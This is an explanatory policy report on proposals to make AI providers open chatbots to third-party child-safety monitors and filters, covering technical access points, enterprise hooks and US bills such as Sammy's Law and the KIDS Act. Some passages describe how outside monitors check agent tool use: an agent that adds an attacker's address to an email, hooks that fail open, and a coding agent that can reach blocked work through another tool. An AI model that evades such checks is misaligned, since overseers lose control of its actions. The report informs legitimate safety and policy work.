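# Should AI Providers Be Required to Allow Third-Party Safety Tools?

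## What would it mean to require access for outside safety tools?

A third-party safety tool is software that filters, moderates, monitors or limits an AI service to protect the person using it, and that comes from someone other than the user or the company running the AI. Examples include a parental app that warns a father when his daughter writes to a chatbot about self-harm, and a filter that a school buys to screen what a language model tells its pupils. What such a tool can do depends on how much of the conversation it can access, and the company running the AI has considerable influence over that. An access mandate would legally require the company to let outside tools connect.

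Legislators have taken up the idea mainly because they worry about children. About half of American teenagers report using chatbots and 11% use them daily, according to the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. By early 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced at least 11 lawsuits blaming the chatbot for psychological harm, and the deaths at issue included the suicide of a 16-year-old. An access requirement could also apply to tools for adults, who might want a filter that the AI company did not write.

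### The services and the tools

An AI provider, such as OpenAI or Google, is a company that runs an AI model and offers it to the public or to developers. Members of the public usually open a consumer account, which is a personal account in the provider's own app, such as ChatGPT. Developers use the application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to send requests to another and get answers. For example, a firm that builds a homework tutor on OpenAI's model sends each pupil's question through the API, pays for the traffic and shows the answer in its own app, so a pupil can use the tutor without ever having had a ChatGPT account.

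Providers' own safety settings and filters are called first-party controls. Outside tools do four kinds of work. Input filters check the prompt, the text a user sends, before it reaches the model. LLM Guard, an open-source example, can remove sensitive data and catch prompt injection, which is text written to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Output filters check the model's reply. One example is ShieldLM, which flags safety problems in Chinese and English replies. It is a guardrail model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe and is often itself a language model. LLM Guard and ShieldLM both appear in *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, a guide from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance.

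A monitor sends alerts about a conversation without changing it. The American parental-control company Bark announced in *Gemini Monitoring for Families and Schools is Here* (2026) that its browser extension could scan what children type to Google's Gemini and warn adults about signs of depression, self-harm, violence or drug use. A settings manager changes limits and does not need to read anything. Qustodio, a parental-control app, blocks apps and caps daily screen time on a phone. In an AI account, a settings manager could, for example, turn off voice chat or set the hours of use.

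### One message, from keyboard to reply

Suppose a 15-year-old opens a chatbot on her phone one evening and asks how to skip meals without her parents noticing.

Software on the girl's phone can record her words before they are sent. One method is a replacement keyboard, such as the one offered by Aura, a parental monitoring company. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, by Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, used Aura's records to study what 3,363 young Americans typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. The study divided the text into 42,355 "user-app-days", each covering everything one child typed into one app in one day. Violent themes and sexual role-play each appeared in 15% of them. The researchers could not see the chatbots' answers, because a keyboard records only typing. BrightCanary, which sells a similar keyboard, tells parents that for most services it captures only what the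 child types. This limits monitoring, because the keyboard's record is the same whether the chatbot gives the girl a careful answer about eating disorders or a list of tricks.

Software that reads the chatbot's screen could capture both sides of a conversation, but only if the maker of the phone's operating system allows it. Bark (2025) covers ChatGPT text chats on Android phones and on the phone it sells. AirDroid, whose Android app scans chatbot conversations for keywords and phrases, tells customers that Apple's restrictions prevent it and most other parental-control apps from monitoring conversations inside iPhone apps. In the Aura study, 98.6% of the children used Apple devices, so for many families the keyboard is the main way for outside tools to monitor chatbot conversations.

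Barnes (2016), in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, a paper for internet engineers, described the general trade-off. A filter at the endpoint, here the user's device, can potentially reach every layer of a communication, so it can block narrowly, but it needs the endpoint's cooperation. The girl can avoid the filter by switching back to the ordinary keyboard or borrowing a friend's laptop.

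Next the phone encrypts her message and sends it across the home network to the provider. A tool on the router can detect which service she is contacting, but it cannot read the message. Cisco's *Understand OpenDNS FamilyShield* describes a typical home filter. When a device looks up the numeric address behind a domain name, the filter refuses the lookup if the site is in an adult category. The same method could block a chatbot entirely, but it could not block advice on skipping meals while allowing help with algebra. A child can get around the filter by using a virtual private network, changing settings, or switching from Wi-Fi to mobile data. To read the encrypted text, a network filter would have to pose as one end of the connection, and Barnes warned that such a filter weakens security for everyone behind it and becomes a target for attackers.

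If the girl opened a tutoring or companionship app that another firm built on the provider's model, her message goes first to that firm's server. The server can filter her message, send it to the model through the API, and filter the reply before showing it to her. Providers already allow for this. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* offers developers a free moderation service and adds that they may prefer to build their own filter. OpenAI will also return moderation scores for the prompt and the reply along with the generated text. An outside filter can therefore work here whenever the developer wants one, but the girl's parents can't choose to use one unless the developer lets them.

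If she opened ChatGPT itself, her message would go to the provider's account system without passing through another developer, and that system would identify her account and the rules that apply to it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that since August 2026 the company has put users into a teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A parent can link an account to the teen's and set quiet hours, or turn off image generation, voice and the memory of earlier chats. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent cannot read the conversations. Trained reviewers look at serious concerns about self-harm and at behaviour that may point to disordered eating, and the parent may then get a notice naming the type of concern, without a transcript. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, but the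 parent is notified if the teen does so. The controls link one teen with one parent or guardian and don't provide for a monitoring company. A third-party monitor or settings manager would need an interface to the same records and settings.

After the account system, the next place to attach a tool is the serving path, the chain of programs that hands the prompt to the model, collects the words it generates and sends them back. A tool here would receive the girl's question before it reached the model, and the answer before it reached her. Chatbots usually stream a reply, showing it word by word as the model produces it, but FINOS points out that a thorough check often needs the whole reply. Holding the text back delays the reply, while checking fragments risks letting something through before the filter detects it. A compromise is to check the reply as it streams and withdraw it if a problem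 appears, though the girl would have a short time to read it first.

The finished reply then crosses the network, again encrypted, and appears on her screen, where a browser extension or an Android monitoring app may read it.

### Three different duties

"Access mandate" can refer to any of three duties, and they attach at different places along this route.

Fair developer access is a duty on providers not to refuse, cut off or disadvantage developers of safety tools who use the model's API. It adds little to what the tools can technically do, but it gives developers more assurance that they can keep using the service. Without it, a provider may, within its contracts and the general law, close a safety company's API account or give it worse terms than other customers. Maheux and colleagues, several of whom work at Aura, used OpenAI's models through its API to sort the children's messages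 into themes. A monitoring company that does the same in its product relies on an AI provider to help it monitor the use of AI. The duty would protect that company, and also one building a safer chatbot for children on someone else's model, but it would not give either company access to conversations in consumer ChatGPT accounts.

Account delegation would require a provider to let a user, or a parent, authorise an outside tool to read conversations and manage settings in a consumer account. The usual model is the U.S. Senate's *Sammy's Law* (2026), a bill about large social media platforms. Delegation would let a monitor see both the 15-year-old's question and the chatbot's answer, on iPhone and Android, and on the borrowed laptop if she logs in there. It would also let a settings manager change the account's settings. Some tools already get partial access by asking for passwords. BrightCanary,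 for example, can show parents a child's Google searches and YouTube views if they set it up with the child's login. A password opens the whole account, whereas a delegated permission can have limits and the family can withdraw it. Delegation alone would not stop a bad answer, because the monitor would see it only after the provider passed on the record, and by then the girl has probably read it.

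A law can also give parents this kind of view without letting in any outside tool. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* describes the CHATBOT Act, which would require AI companies to build "family accounts" through which parents can monitor a child's conversations. Because the companies would provide these controls themselves, the requirement is not an access mandate.

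An in-line filtering duty would require providers to let an outside tool check a prompt or reply, and block or change it, before delivery. Of the three duties, only this one would reliably let a third party keep the list of tricks off the girl's screen in the provider's own app. An extension can perhaps hide text on a web page, but on an iPhone an outside tool can do little short of blocking the app. This duty would also be the most demanding for providers, since live conversations would have to pass through another company's software. Someone would have to decide whether to send replies unchecked or make users wait when that software is slow or fails.

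### Researchers and auditors

Requiring access for safety tools differs from opening AI systems to researchers and auditors, though proposals for both use much of the same vocabulary. An auditor studies a system and publishes the findings, while a safety tool works for one person, for as long as that person or a parent wants it, and needs access to that person's conversations.

The California State Assembly lists independent evaluation and access for parental-control tools as separate missing protections. For the first, it suggests that approved researchers could set up test accounts, try known ways around parental controls, and publish the results so that parents can compare platforms. For the second, it suggests that legislation could make major platforms provide standard interfaces for parental-control tools. Only the second is an access mandate. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021),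 an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, makes the same division. It presents middleware and access for third-party auditors as two of four policy ideas at a conference. Middleware is independent software between a platform and its users that selects or filters content by the user's choice.

A law could require AI providers to give access to auditors and researchers, to monitoring apps, or to both. Auditors can use test accounts, so they don't need to read a real child's messages, while monitoring apps could be connected to millions of consumer accounts. An argument for one kind of access therefore doesn't automatically support the other. However, auditors could also test whether the safety tools perform as their makers claim.

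### What each side claims

Supporters of a mandate argue that families need protection that does not depend on each company's goodwill. The California State Assembly notes that teenagers use about 40 apps on average. Each platform's controls cover only that platform, and companies that earn money from attention have reasons not to limit it. An outside tool could apply one family's rules across all of them. In Stanford HAI's account of the middleware proposal, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a broader version of this argument about search engines and social media. He argued that users should control what they see because large private companies have neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to decide for them.

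Opponents argue that a mandate would create new dangers and that better remedies exist. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours parental control in principle, warned that the interfaces required by Sammy's Law could create security weaknesses in large platforms and expose other children's data, and that the bill could burden the makers of safety tools. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) objected to the wider rush of chatbot legislation, with nearly 100 state bills so far, and asked lawmakers to promote parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Platforms also claim that only they can sort through their own data quickly enough, which Fukuyama reported and regarded as untested.

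## What access do AI providers give today?

An access mandate would change some products more than others. Developers who build on a model's API can already run almost any filter on its inputs and outputs. Large employers can connect outside monitoring software to their staff's AI accounts, and some can have an outside service block a prompt before it reaches the model. A parent whose child uses ChatGPT has no official way to connect a third-party safety tool.

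### Developers who build on the API

A firm such as the homework tutor's developer can filter both prompts and replies on its own server without asking the provider. Enkrypt AI, which sells such filters, tells customers to place them in the application's request path. The firm pays for the extra calls, and the pupil waits a little longer for each reply.

Providers give outside monitors little help with traffic from applications that developers build on their APIs. Enkrypt AI sells a monitor that reads the compliance logs of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, but those logs leave out these applications. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives its API customers a log of sign-ins and settings changes. *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* states that this log doesn't record users' interactions with the model. A monitoring company therefore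 has to persuade each developer separately to hand over conversations.

Contracts limit what developers can do with a provider's models. For example, OpenAI's 2023 business terms let customers train classifiers on its models' output but not distribute or sell them, which ruled out one cheap way of making a commercial guardrail model. A provider can also reduce a customer's access to its models at short notice, as Anthropic did to the coding tool Windsurf in 2025. Fair developer access would address the risk of sudden cuts.

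### Business accounts

Employers who buy AI accounts for their staff get something close to account delegation, except that the employer gives the permission and the employee need not agree. OpenAI announced a compliance interface for business customers in *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). Since December 2025, it has exported the data as log files that arrive within minutes. Enkrypt AI's monitor uses these logs to read employees' messages, their uploaded files, the queries ChatGPT sends to connected apps, and the work of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A tool with this kind of access could warn someone soon after a worrying exchange but couldn't prevent it.

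Anthropic's equivalent covers Claude Enterprise. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, outside software can retrieve chats, files and transcripts of agent sessions, at up to 600 requests a minute for each organisation, and can also delete content. Companies that sell monitoring products can apply to join Anthropic's programme of listed integrations. Anthropic explains in *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* that when an employee deletes a chat, its messages and files are deleted too, and the interface then shows little more than that the chat existed and when it was deleted. If providers offered families the same interface, teenagers would probably soon discover that they could hide a conversation by deleting it.

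Anthropic also lets an outside service intervene before the model answers. It launched this feature in beta on August 5, 2026. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) names four security companies whose servers can do the checking: Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler. Any other vendor can build a server to the published specification.

When an employee submits a prompt, Anthropic's servers send the text of the conversation to an outside server and wait for it to reply "allow" or "deny". A denied prompt never reaches the model, and the employee sees a message with the reason. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, a guide for administrators, customers mostly use the check to stop staff from pasting in confidential or regulated data. Unlike parental monitors, the check runs on Anthropic's side, so it works the same way on a phone, in a browser or in Slack, and nobody has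 to install anything on a device.

The outside server has five seconds to answer by default and ten at most. According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, the employer chooses whether Claude refuses a prompt or processes it unchecked when the server is late or offline. The default is to process it. If the server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it and applies the employer's choice to every prompt. After ten minutes, Anthropic starts testing whether the server has recovered. If the employer chose to refuse unchecked prompts, a fault at a security vendor could therefore lock all its staff out of Claude.

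The hook also has limits that would matter for child safety. It receives text that Anthropic extracts from attachments, but not images, so a screenshot of a document goes unchecked. The outside server can't edit a prompt, even to remove one sentence. A denied message stays in the conversation, and Anthropic sends it again with each new message, so one false alarm can block the conversation until the user edits the offending text or starts a new chat.

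Most importantly, the hook doesn't check Claude's final reply. Anthropic sends the outside server the conversation so far with each prompt, so the server receives a reply only when the user writes again. If a consumer chatbot had the same hook, a safety tool could stop the 15-year-old's question about skipping meals, but if it let the question through, any list of tricks in the reply would reach her screen unchecked. So Claude Enterprise provides roughly half of what an in-line filtering duty would require.

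Anthropic presents the hook as a way to prevent data leaks. Levi (2026) argued in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, a review for the security company Mint, that this description is too narrow and called the hook "a general enforcement point at the model boundary". For example, an outside server could use it to enforce rules about self-harm.

Anthropic's hook is strong evidence that live checking by an outside company is technically possible, but weaker evidence that it would work for consumers. Only an organisation's owners can switch the hook on. Organisations usually have security staff to run it, and they can test it in a "shadow mode" that records verdicts without blocking anyone. A parent would need a finished product that someone else had tested.

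### Agents that take actions

An AI agent can use tools to take actions such as sending an email, searching a database or running a command on a computer. Some providers let an outside service approve or block these actions. This is a different task from reading a conversation for signs of distress, but the interfaces show how providers handle delay and failure.

Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can check with an outside security service before each use of a tool. Microsoft sends that service the user's message, recent chat history, the results of earlier tool use, the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool and the exact values it plans to enter. In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent prepares a message with an attacker's address in the BCC field. The outside service spots the address and blocks the email.

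The service has one second to answer. If it doesn't, Microsoft says, the agent proceeds as if the action were approved. Microsoft's set-up guide is inconsistent about whether a customer can change this. According to one part, an administrator can choose to block the query when the service is late or returns an error, but according to a note further down, the tool runs as planned after one second. Pangea, a security company whose product uses the interface, tells its customers that the administrator's setting applies. It also says the interface doesn't let its product scan a tool's results or remove sensitive text. If a customer selects a rule that would edit something, the product only reports the problem and lets the action proceed.

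Coding agents have a more flexible version. In Codex, a hook is a script that runs on the programmer's machine at set moments, such as just before the agent executes a command. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that the script can block or rewrite the command and has ten minutes to finish unless someone sets a shorter limit. An employer can install hooks that its staff can't turn off. But OpenAI calls the check a "guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. The hook also misses web searches and some kinds of commands.

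A broken script usually doesn't block the agent's action. *Hook Gotchas* (2026), a guide for Codex users, warns that a script must exit with code 2 to stop an action. If it exits with code 1, Codex assumes the script has failed, records an error and runs the command anyway. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, behaves similarly by default. According to the unofficial guide claude.nagdy.me, a newer setting lets users block the action when a script fails.

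Letting the action through makes sense in an office, where a faulty security script could otherwise stop work. It makes less sense for a child's account, because the child would lose protection whenever the filter's maker had an outage. Blocking by default, however, would keep the child from using the chatbot for homework during the outage. A law on in-line filtering could leave the choice to parents, much as Anthropic leaves it to employers, but it would still need to set a default, which many families would probably never change.

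### What parents get

OpenAI has steadily expanded its parental controls since launching them on September 29, 2025. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the launch version, which already had quiet hours and most of today's feature switches, and let parents keep their teenager's conversations out of model training. OpenAI also promised to alert parents by email, text message and phone notification if its reviewers saw signs of acute distress. In July 2026, according to an update to that post and its Portuguese edition, *Apresentamos o controle dos pais* (2025), OpenAI added alerts for parents whose child loses an account over violent activity. It also let parents make new chats open in Study Mode, which guides pupils with questions. In August, it added scheduled study hours and alerts about eating disorders.

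The current version also covers agents, and parents can turn off ChatGPT's built-in web browser and stop code that ChatGPT runs from going online. OpenAI is also introducing notices for when a serious concern about violence leads ChatGPT to end a conversation or OpenAI to temporarily suspend an account. Most features, and the use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models, stay on until a parent turns them off.

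Parents still can't read the conversations, and OpenAI's support staff won't give them transcripts on request. The company warns that the notices are not real-time monitoring and may miss problems. It says it limits what parents see to protect teenagers' privacy.

An account delegation duty would therefore require two very different changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to let outside apps manage settings that parents can already control. It would also have to let those apps read conversations, which would mean dropping its deliberate rule against showing them to parents. OpenAI already exports transcripts for employers, so the obstacle to sharing conversations is mainly its policy.

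Google has opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, its parental-control service, according to *Top 5 AI Platforms Kids Are Using* (Scovell, 2024), a guide that Bark updated in May 2025. Parents can switch Gemini off in Family Link. In April 2026, Meta announced an "insights" tab that shows parents who supervise a teenager on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram which topics the teenager has raised with the Meta AI chatbot, Dawan Africa reported. These parents therefore routinely learn more than they would from ChatGPT's controls.

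Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, took the most drastic step. According to the California State Assembly, it introduced age checks and eventually banned minors from open-ended chats, but only after the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and a series of lawsuits. If the age checks work, the ban leaves little for an outside tool to monitor on that service.

All of these are first-party controls, and none of the companies advertises a way for an outside safety tool to connect to them.

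### How monitoring apps get in anyway

Without an interface from the AI provider, monitoring apps collect what they can from the child's device. Android has accessibility services for software that, for example, reads the screen aloud to a blind person. An app with permission to use these services can read text in other apps, including both sides of a chat. According to Scovell, Bark monitors conversations with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, on Android phones and on the phone that Bark sells. The permission also covers apps other than chatbots, so the monitoring app may be able to read private messages and banking details.

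Other tools take screenshots at intervals and use software to read the words in them, or read the page through a browser extension. Extensions tend to break when a provider redesigns its site, and they don't work inside phone apps.

Some workplace tools check prompts on the employee's computer before they leave it. dope.security's *ChatGPT DLP* describes a program that intercepts text an employee submits to ChatGPT, checks it for content such as personal data or source code, and then blocks it, warns the employee or lets it through. The program needs no help from OpenAI, but it does need a degree of control over the device that employers have with company laptops and parents seldom have with a teenager's phone.

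iPhones are harder still, since Apple's restrictions leave monitoring apps with little more than a replacement keyboard such as Aura's. Even the keyboard depends on the AI provider's tolerance, because Apple lets an app's developer refuse outside keyboards. Android lets developers block screenshots of their apps in much the same way. A provider that wanted to shut out monitoring apps could go a long way towards doing so with an ordinary software update, and fair developer access wouldn't stop it, because these apps don't use the model's API to capture conversations.

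Where monitoring fails, families can only block the chatbot or limit the hours of use. Bark can block ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI completely, or only during school and homework time.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is published by its developer for anyone to download and run. Whoever runs the model controls its prompts and replies, and can check both without anyone's permission. Free guardrail models can do this checking, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, though their accuracy varies. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against a written policy the user supplies. A school could, for instance, write its own rules on dieting advice and change them without training a new model.

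OpenAI worked on that release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that started in February 2025 to give organisations free safety software. Its backers include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. ROOST lowers the cost of building a safety layer, but it doesn't give anyone a way to add that layer to ChatGPT or Gemini.

For most families, open-weight models are only an indirect alternative. Few parents will run a model at home, so they would depend on a company to build a safer chatbot for children, and on their children using it instead of the chatbots their friends use. A company can add a filter to an open-weight model, but a teenager with some technical skill can download the same model and run it without one.

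The table sets the access that outside tools have now against each form of duty.

| Product | Fair developer access | Account delegation | In-line filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model APIs | Available in practice, but providers can withdraw it | Does not apply: the developer holds the conversations | Yes, for prompts and replies, if the developer wants it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Vendors can build on the compliance logs | Reading only, with the employer's permission and a delay of minutes | None through the compliance logs |
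| Claude Enterprise | Any vendor can build a hook server; vendors apply to join the Compliance API programme | Reading and deletion, with the employer's permission | Prompts and tool use, but not final replies |
| Copilot Studio agents | Any vendor can build to Microsoft's specification | None through this hook, though it shares recent chat history | Tool use only, with a one-second limit |
| Codex and Claude Code | Anyone can write a hook | Hooks can record sessions on the user's machine | Tool use, with gaps |
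| Consumer accounts (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Character.AI) | Does not reach these accounts | None; parents get first-party controls | None |
| Open-weight models | No provider can cut off a downloaded copy | Whoever runs the model decides | Yes, for prompts and replies |

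## Which laws and bills would require access?

Sammy's Law, the American bill that goes furthest towards account delegation, covers large social media platforms but appears to leave out stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most bills about chatbots would instead require AI companies to build the protections themselves. A few broader laws give people rights over their online data, but none clearly lets a parent connect a monitoring app to a child's AI account.

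### How Sammy's Law would work

Senator Jon Husted introduced the Senate version, S. 4159, in March 2026 with Katie Britt and Mark Warner. The bill is named after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died in 2021 after taking a pill containing fentanyl he had bought through Snapchat.

The bill would require large social media platforms to build interfaces that let a family give a registered safety company partial control of a child's account. A platform counts as large if it has more than 100 million monthly users worldwide or more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Existing platforms would have 180 days to comply, and a service that later passed either threshold would have 30 days.

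*Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy's Law to give parents new online safety tools* (Knowles, 2026) reported that supporters promote the bill as a help to parents. But under the U.S. Senate text, parents can delegate access only for a child under 13, and children from 13 to 16 decide for themselves. The father of the 15-year-old who asked how to skip meals couldn't connect a monitor unless she agreed, and she could withdraw her permission at any time. Many social networks ban children under 13, so parents could act alone on relatively few accounts.

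A tool with permission could manage the child's interactions, content and settings "in the same manner as is available to the child", but only to protect the child from harm. On a social network, it could presumably block a stranger or tighten the privacy settings. If Congress applied the same wording to AI accounts, a tool could perhaps turn off the memory of earlier chats. It might not be able to set quiet hours in ChatGPT, because OpenAI gives that control to the linked parent and not to the teenager. The wording also would not provide for in-line filtering, in which a tool checks a reply before the child sees it, because the child cannot do that either.

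The platform would also have to send the tool copies of what the child writes and receives. It could limit how often it sent them, but to no less than once an hour. That could be much slower than the compliance logs that employers get from ChatGPT Enterprise. The tool would get only material from after the family gave permission, and each item would be available for 30 days, so a parent who became worried in May couldn't use the interface to look through chats from March.

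### Rules for the companies that make the tools

Before getting access, a safety company would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency. It would have to show that it uses the data only to protect children, keeps it secure and has no controlling ties to a "covered nation", which American defence law defines as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The company couldn't sell the data and would have to delete most of it within five days of receiving it.

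An independent firm would audit each company every year. The FTC would receive the full report and publish a summary. The FTC could suspend or remove a company that broke the rules. The company could appeal, and it would usually have 45 days to fix a problem found in an audit.

These checks mostly concern how a company handles data. Neither registration nor the audit requires it to show how well its software recognises a child in danger. A tool that missed most warning signs could probably stay registered as long as the company protected the data and didn't mislead its customers.

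The company could show parents only what a reasonable parent would need to understand that the child faced one of 14 listed harms. These include suicide, anxiety, depression, eating disorders, violence, substance abuse, harassment, sexual abuse and fraud. The list also covers a child giving out a home address, phone number, social security number or bank details. The girl's question about skipping meals would probably qualify under eating disorders, so her father could get an alert even though she had authorised the tool herself.

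The list fits social media better than it fits AI. It doesn't include a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, although a tool might be able to report that as anxiety or depression.

The company would have to keep the material it had shown to a parent until the family asked the company to delete it, the child turned 17 or the FTC removed the company from the register. The bill is inconsistent about how soon the company would have to delete other data after a family withdrew permission, with one clause allowing five days and another allowing 15.

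A platform that can't read its users' encrypted messages would have to let the child or parent add the safety company as a recipient, so that the company received each message when the other participants did. The platform wouldn't have to break the encryption. This provision would matter little for an ordinary chatbot, since the provider's servers have to process the text to answer it.

The bill would also override state laws that require large social media platforms to open such interfaces. States could still enforce their general consumer-protection, contract and injury laws. The bill would protect a platform that followed the federal rules in good faith from damages claims over the data it had transferred.

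### The House version and its prospects

Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz and five colleagues had introduced a House version, H.R. 2657, in April 2025. It has the same basic design but gives parents more power and puts tighter limits on who may make the tools.

| Provision | Senate bill (S. 4159) | House bill (H.R. 2657) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise a tool | The child from 13; a parent only for a child under 13 | The child from 13, or a parent of any child under 17 |
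| Who may offer one | Companies not controlled by a covered nation | Companies based in the United States and free of foreign control |
| Data storage | No general requirement to store data in the United States | Only on hardware in the United States |
| Deletion after receipt | 5 days | 14 days |
| Deletion after the family leaves | 5 or 15 days, depending on the clause | 30 days |
| Harms reportable to parents | 14 | The same 14, plus academic dishonesty |
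| Encrypted messages | A separate route for a chosen recipient | No special rule |
| Deadline for existing platforms | 180 days after enactment | 30 days after the FTC issues guidance, which is due within 180 days |

The difference over parental consent would matter most to the 15-year-old's family. Under the House bill, her father could connect the monitor without her agreement, though the platform would have to tell her.

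Academic dishonesty would matter more for chatbots than for social media. If Congress extended the House bill to AI accounts, a safety company could alert parents when a child asked a chatbot to write an essay. Some parents would welcome these alerts, but they could easily outnumber alerts about self-harm.

Neither version had become law by early December 2026. A House subcommittee approved H.R. 2657 by voice vote, and the full committee scheduled it for a session on March 5, 2026, according to CongressDocket's *Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (2026). The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. Britt was still campaigning for it in July, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 24* (2026) doesn't list it among the five bills on the agenda for the August 5 meeting on children's online safety. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will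 lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Would Sammy's Law cover a chatbot?

The other requirements for counting as a social media platform are a bigger obstacle than size. The service must have a feature that lets a child share images, text or video with users the child knows only through the service. It must also run on a website or mobile app, and its terms must not ban children.

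ChatGPT appears to fall outside the U.S. Senate bill, although it easily passes the size test. A teenager who types a question into a plain chatbot shares text with a company's software, not with another user. The bill doesn't define "user", but it refers to people the child has "met, identified, or become aware of" through the service. A court would have to read that wording very broadly to include a language model.

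If an AI provider added a public gallery where teenagers posted pictures for strangers to see, its whole service might come under the bill. Adding group chats might not have that effect, because the bill exempts some services where children meet strangers only when another user adds them to a conversation.

A companion app with shared characters is closer to social media. Suppose the app lets a 15-year-old design a character, write its greeting and publish it for strangers to chat with. She is sharing text with other users, so the app probably meets the condition. The safety tool could then get anything "created by or sent to" her through the account. On an ordinary reading, that includes her private conversations with the characters, even though the bill covers the app only because of the public sharing.

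Most companion apps still would not be covered because they are too small. Character.AI had roughly 20 million monthly users in 2025, a fifth of the bill's threshold, and its revenue was far below $1 billion.

The bill most clearly covers chatbots inside social networks. Instagram lets children share pictures with strangers and has far more than 100 million users. If a child talks to Meta AI in her Instagram messages, the replies arrive through an account that the bill covers. The definition of user data includes any text sent to the child through the account, even if the drafters had messages from people in mind, as Meta could argue.

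A monitor could therefore see the question about skipping meals if the girl asked Meta AI on Instagram, but the bill wouldn't give it access to the same question in ChatGPT. The bill wouldn't cover Gemini either, even though Google owns YouTube, because the definition applies to each service separately.

Congress could close this gap by adding chatbots to the definition. It could use the wording in the KIDS Act, a larger package on children's safety, which defines a chatbot as an AI system, marketed to consumers, that holds conversations in natural language and produces or selects content in response. To extend Sammy's Law properly, Congress would also need to reconsider the list of harms, the hourly transfers and the rule that lets a tool do only what the child can do.

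### What the AI bills require instead

The House passed the KIDS Act (Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act) by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The bill combines 13 proposals from members of both parties. It passed under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which it exceeded by 11 votes.

The KIDS Act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), does not include Sammy's Law. It does not require anyone to build interfaces for outside safety tools, and it makes only two small allowances for them.

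One is a clause in the part on social media, under which the rules on parental tools don't prevent a parent from authorising a third party to apply the required safeguards. A parent could hire a safety company, but the platform wouldn't have to let that company connect. The clause also applies only to platforms whose main purpose is sharing users' content, so it wouldn't cover a plain chatbot.

The other opening is a guide to good practice. The Commerce Department would set up a partnership with parents, researchers, online platforms and others. Within two years of its creation, the partnership would publish a "playbook" for developers that includes advice on third-party safety software. AI providers would not have to follow the advice.

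Another clause in the KIDS Act works against account delegation, because it bars reading the bill as requiring anyone to disclose a minor's messages, search history or other communications. A regulator therefore couldn't make OpenAI share transcripts by citing the bill's general language about empowering parents.

The part on chatbots contains only first-party duties. A chatbot couldn't falsely tell a minor that it was a licensed professional. At the start of the first conversation and whenever the minor asked, it would have to disclose that it was an AI system. It would also have to give crisis line details if the minor brought up suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. Companies would need policies on sexual exploitation and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol to minors.

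These duties wouldn't do much for the girl who wants to skip meals, because the required policies don't cover eating disorders and she doesn't mention suicide. The bill would give parents new tools for social networks and online games, but its chatbot section doesn't require parental controls. OpenAI's existing controls for ChatGPT would remain voluntary under the bill.

The KIDS Act leaves room for stronger state laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes it as a federal "floor" and suggests that a state could give parents further controls. A state might therefore be able to require account delegation for chatbots. Sammy's Law probably wouldn't block such a requirement, because it overrides only state mandates on large social media platforms, and its definition of those platforms leaves out ChatGPT.

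The KIDS Act faces difficulties in the Senate. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) pointed to a competing Senate measure. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, a duty the House removed.

On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved that bill and three others, including an amended version of the CHATBOT Act, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The CHATBOT Act's family accounts come closest to what a monitoring app offers, though the AI companies would run the accounts.

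The committee also approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would make AI companies build safety and privacy safeguards into chatbots for minors, according to Senator Markey's office (*Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff unveiled a similar bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a framework to make chatbot companies prioritize safety, privacy and the role of parents. Curtis named unhealthy emotional dependence among his concerns, which is not one of the dangers listed in Sammy's Law. The sponsors of both bills present them as duties on AI companies, not as a way to give outside tools access.

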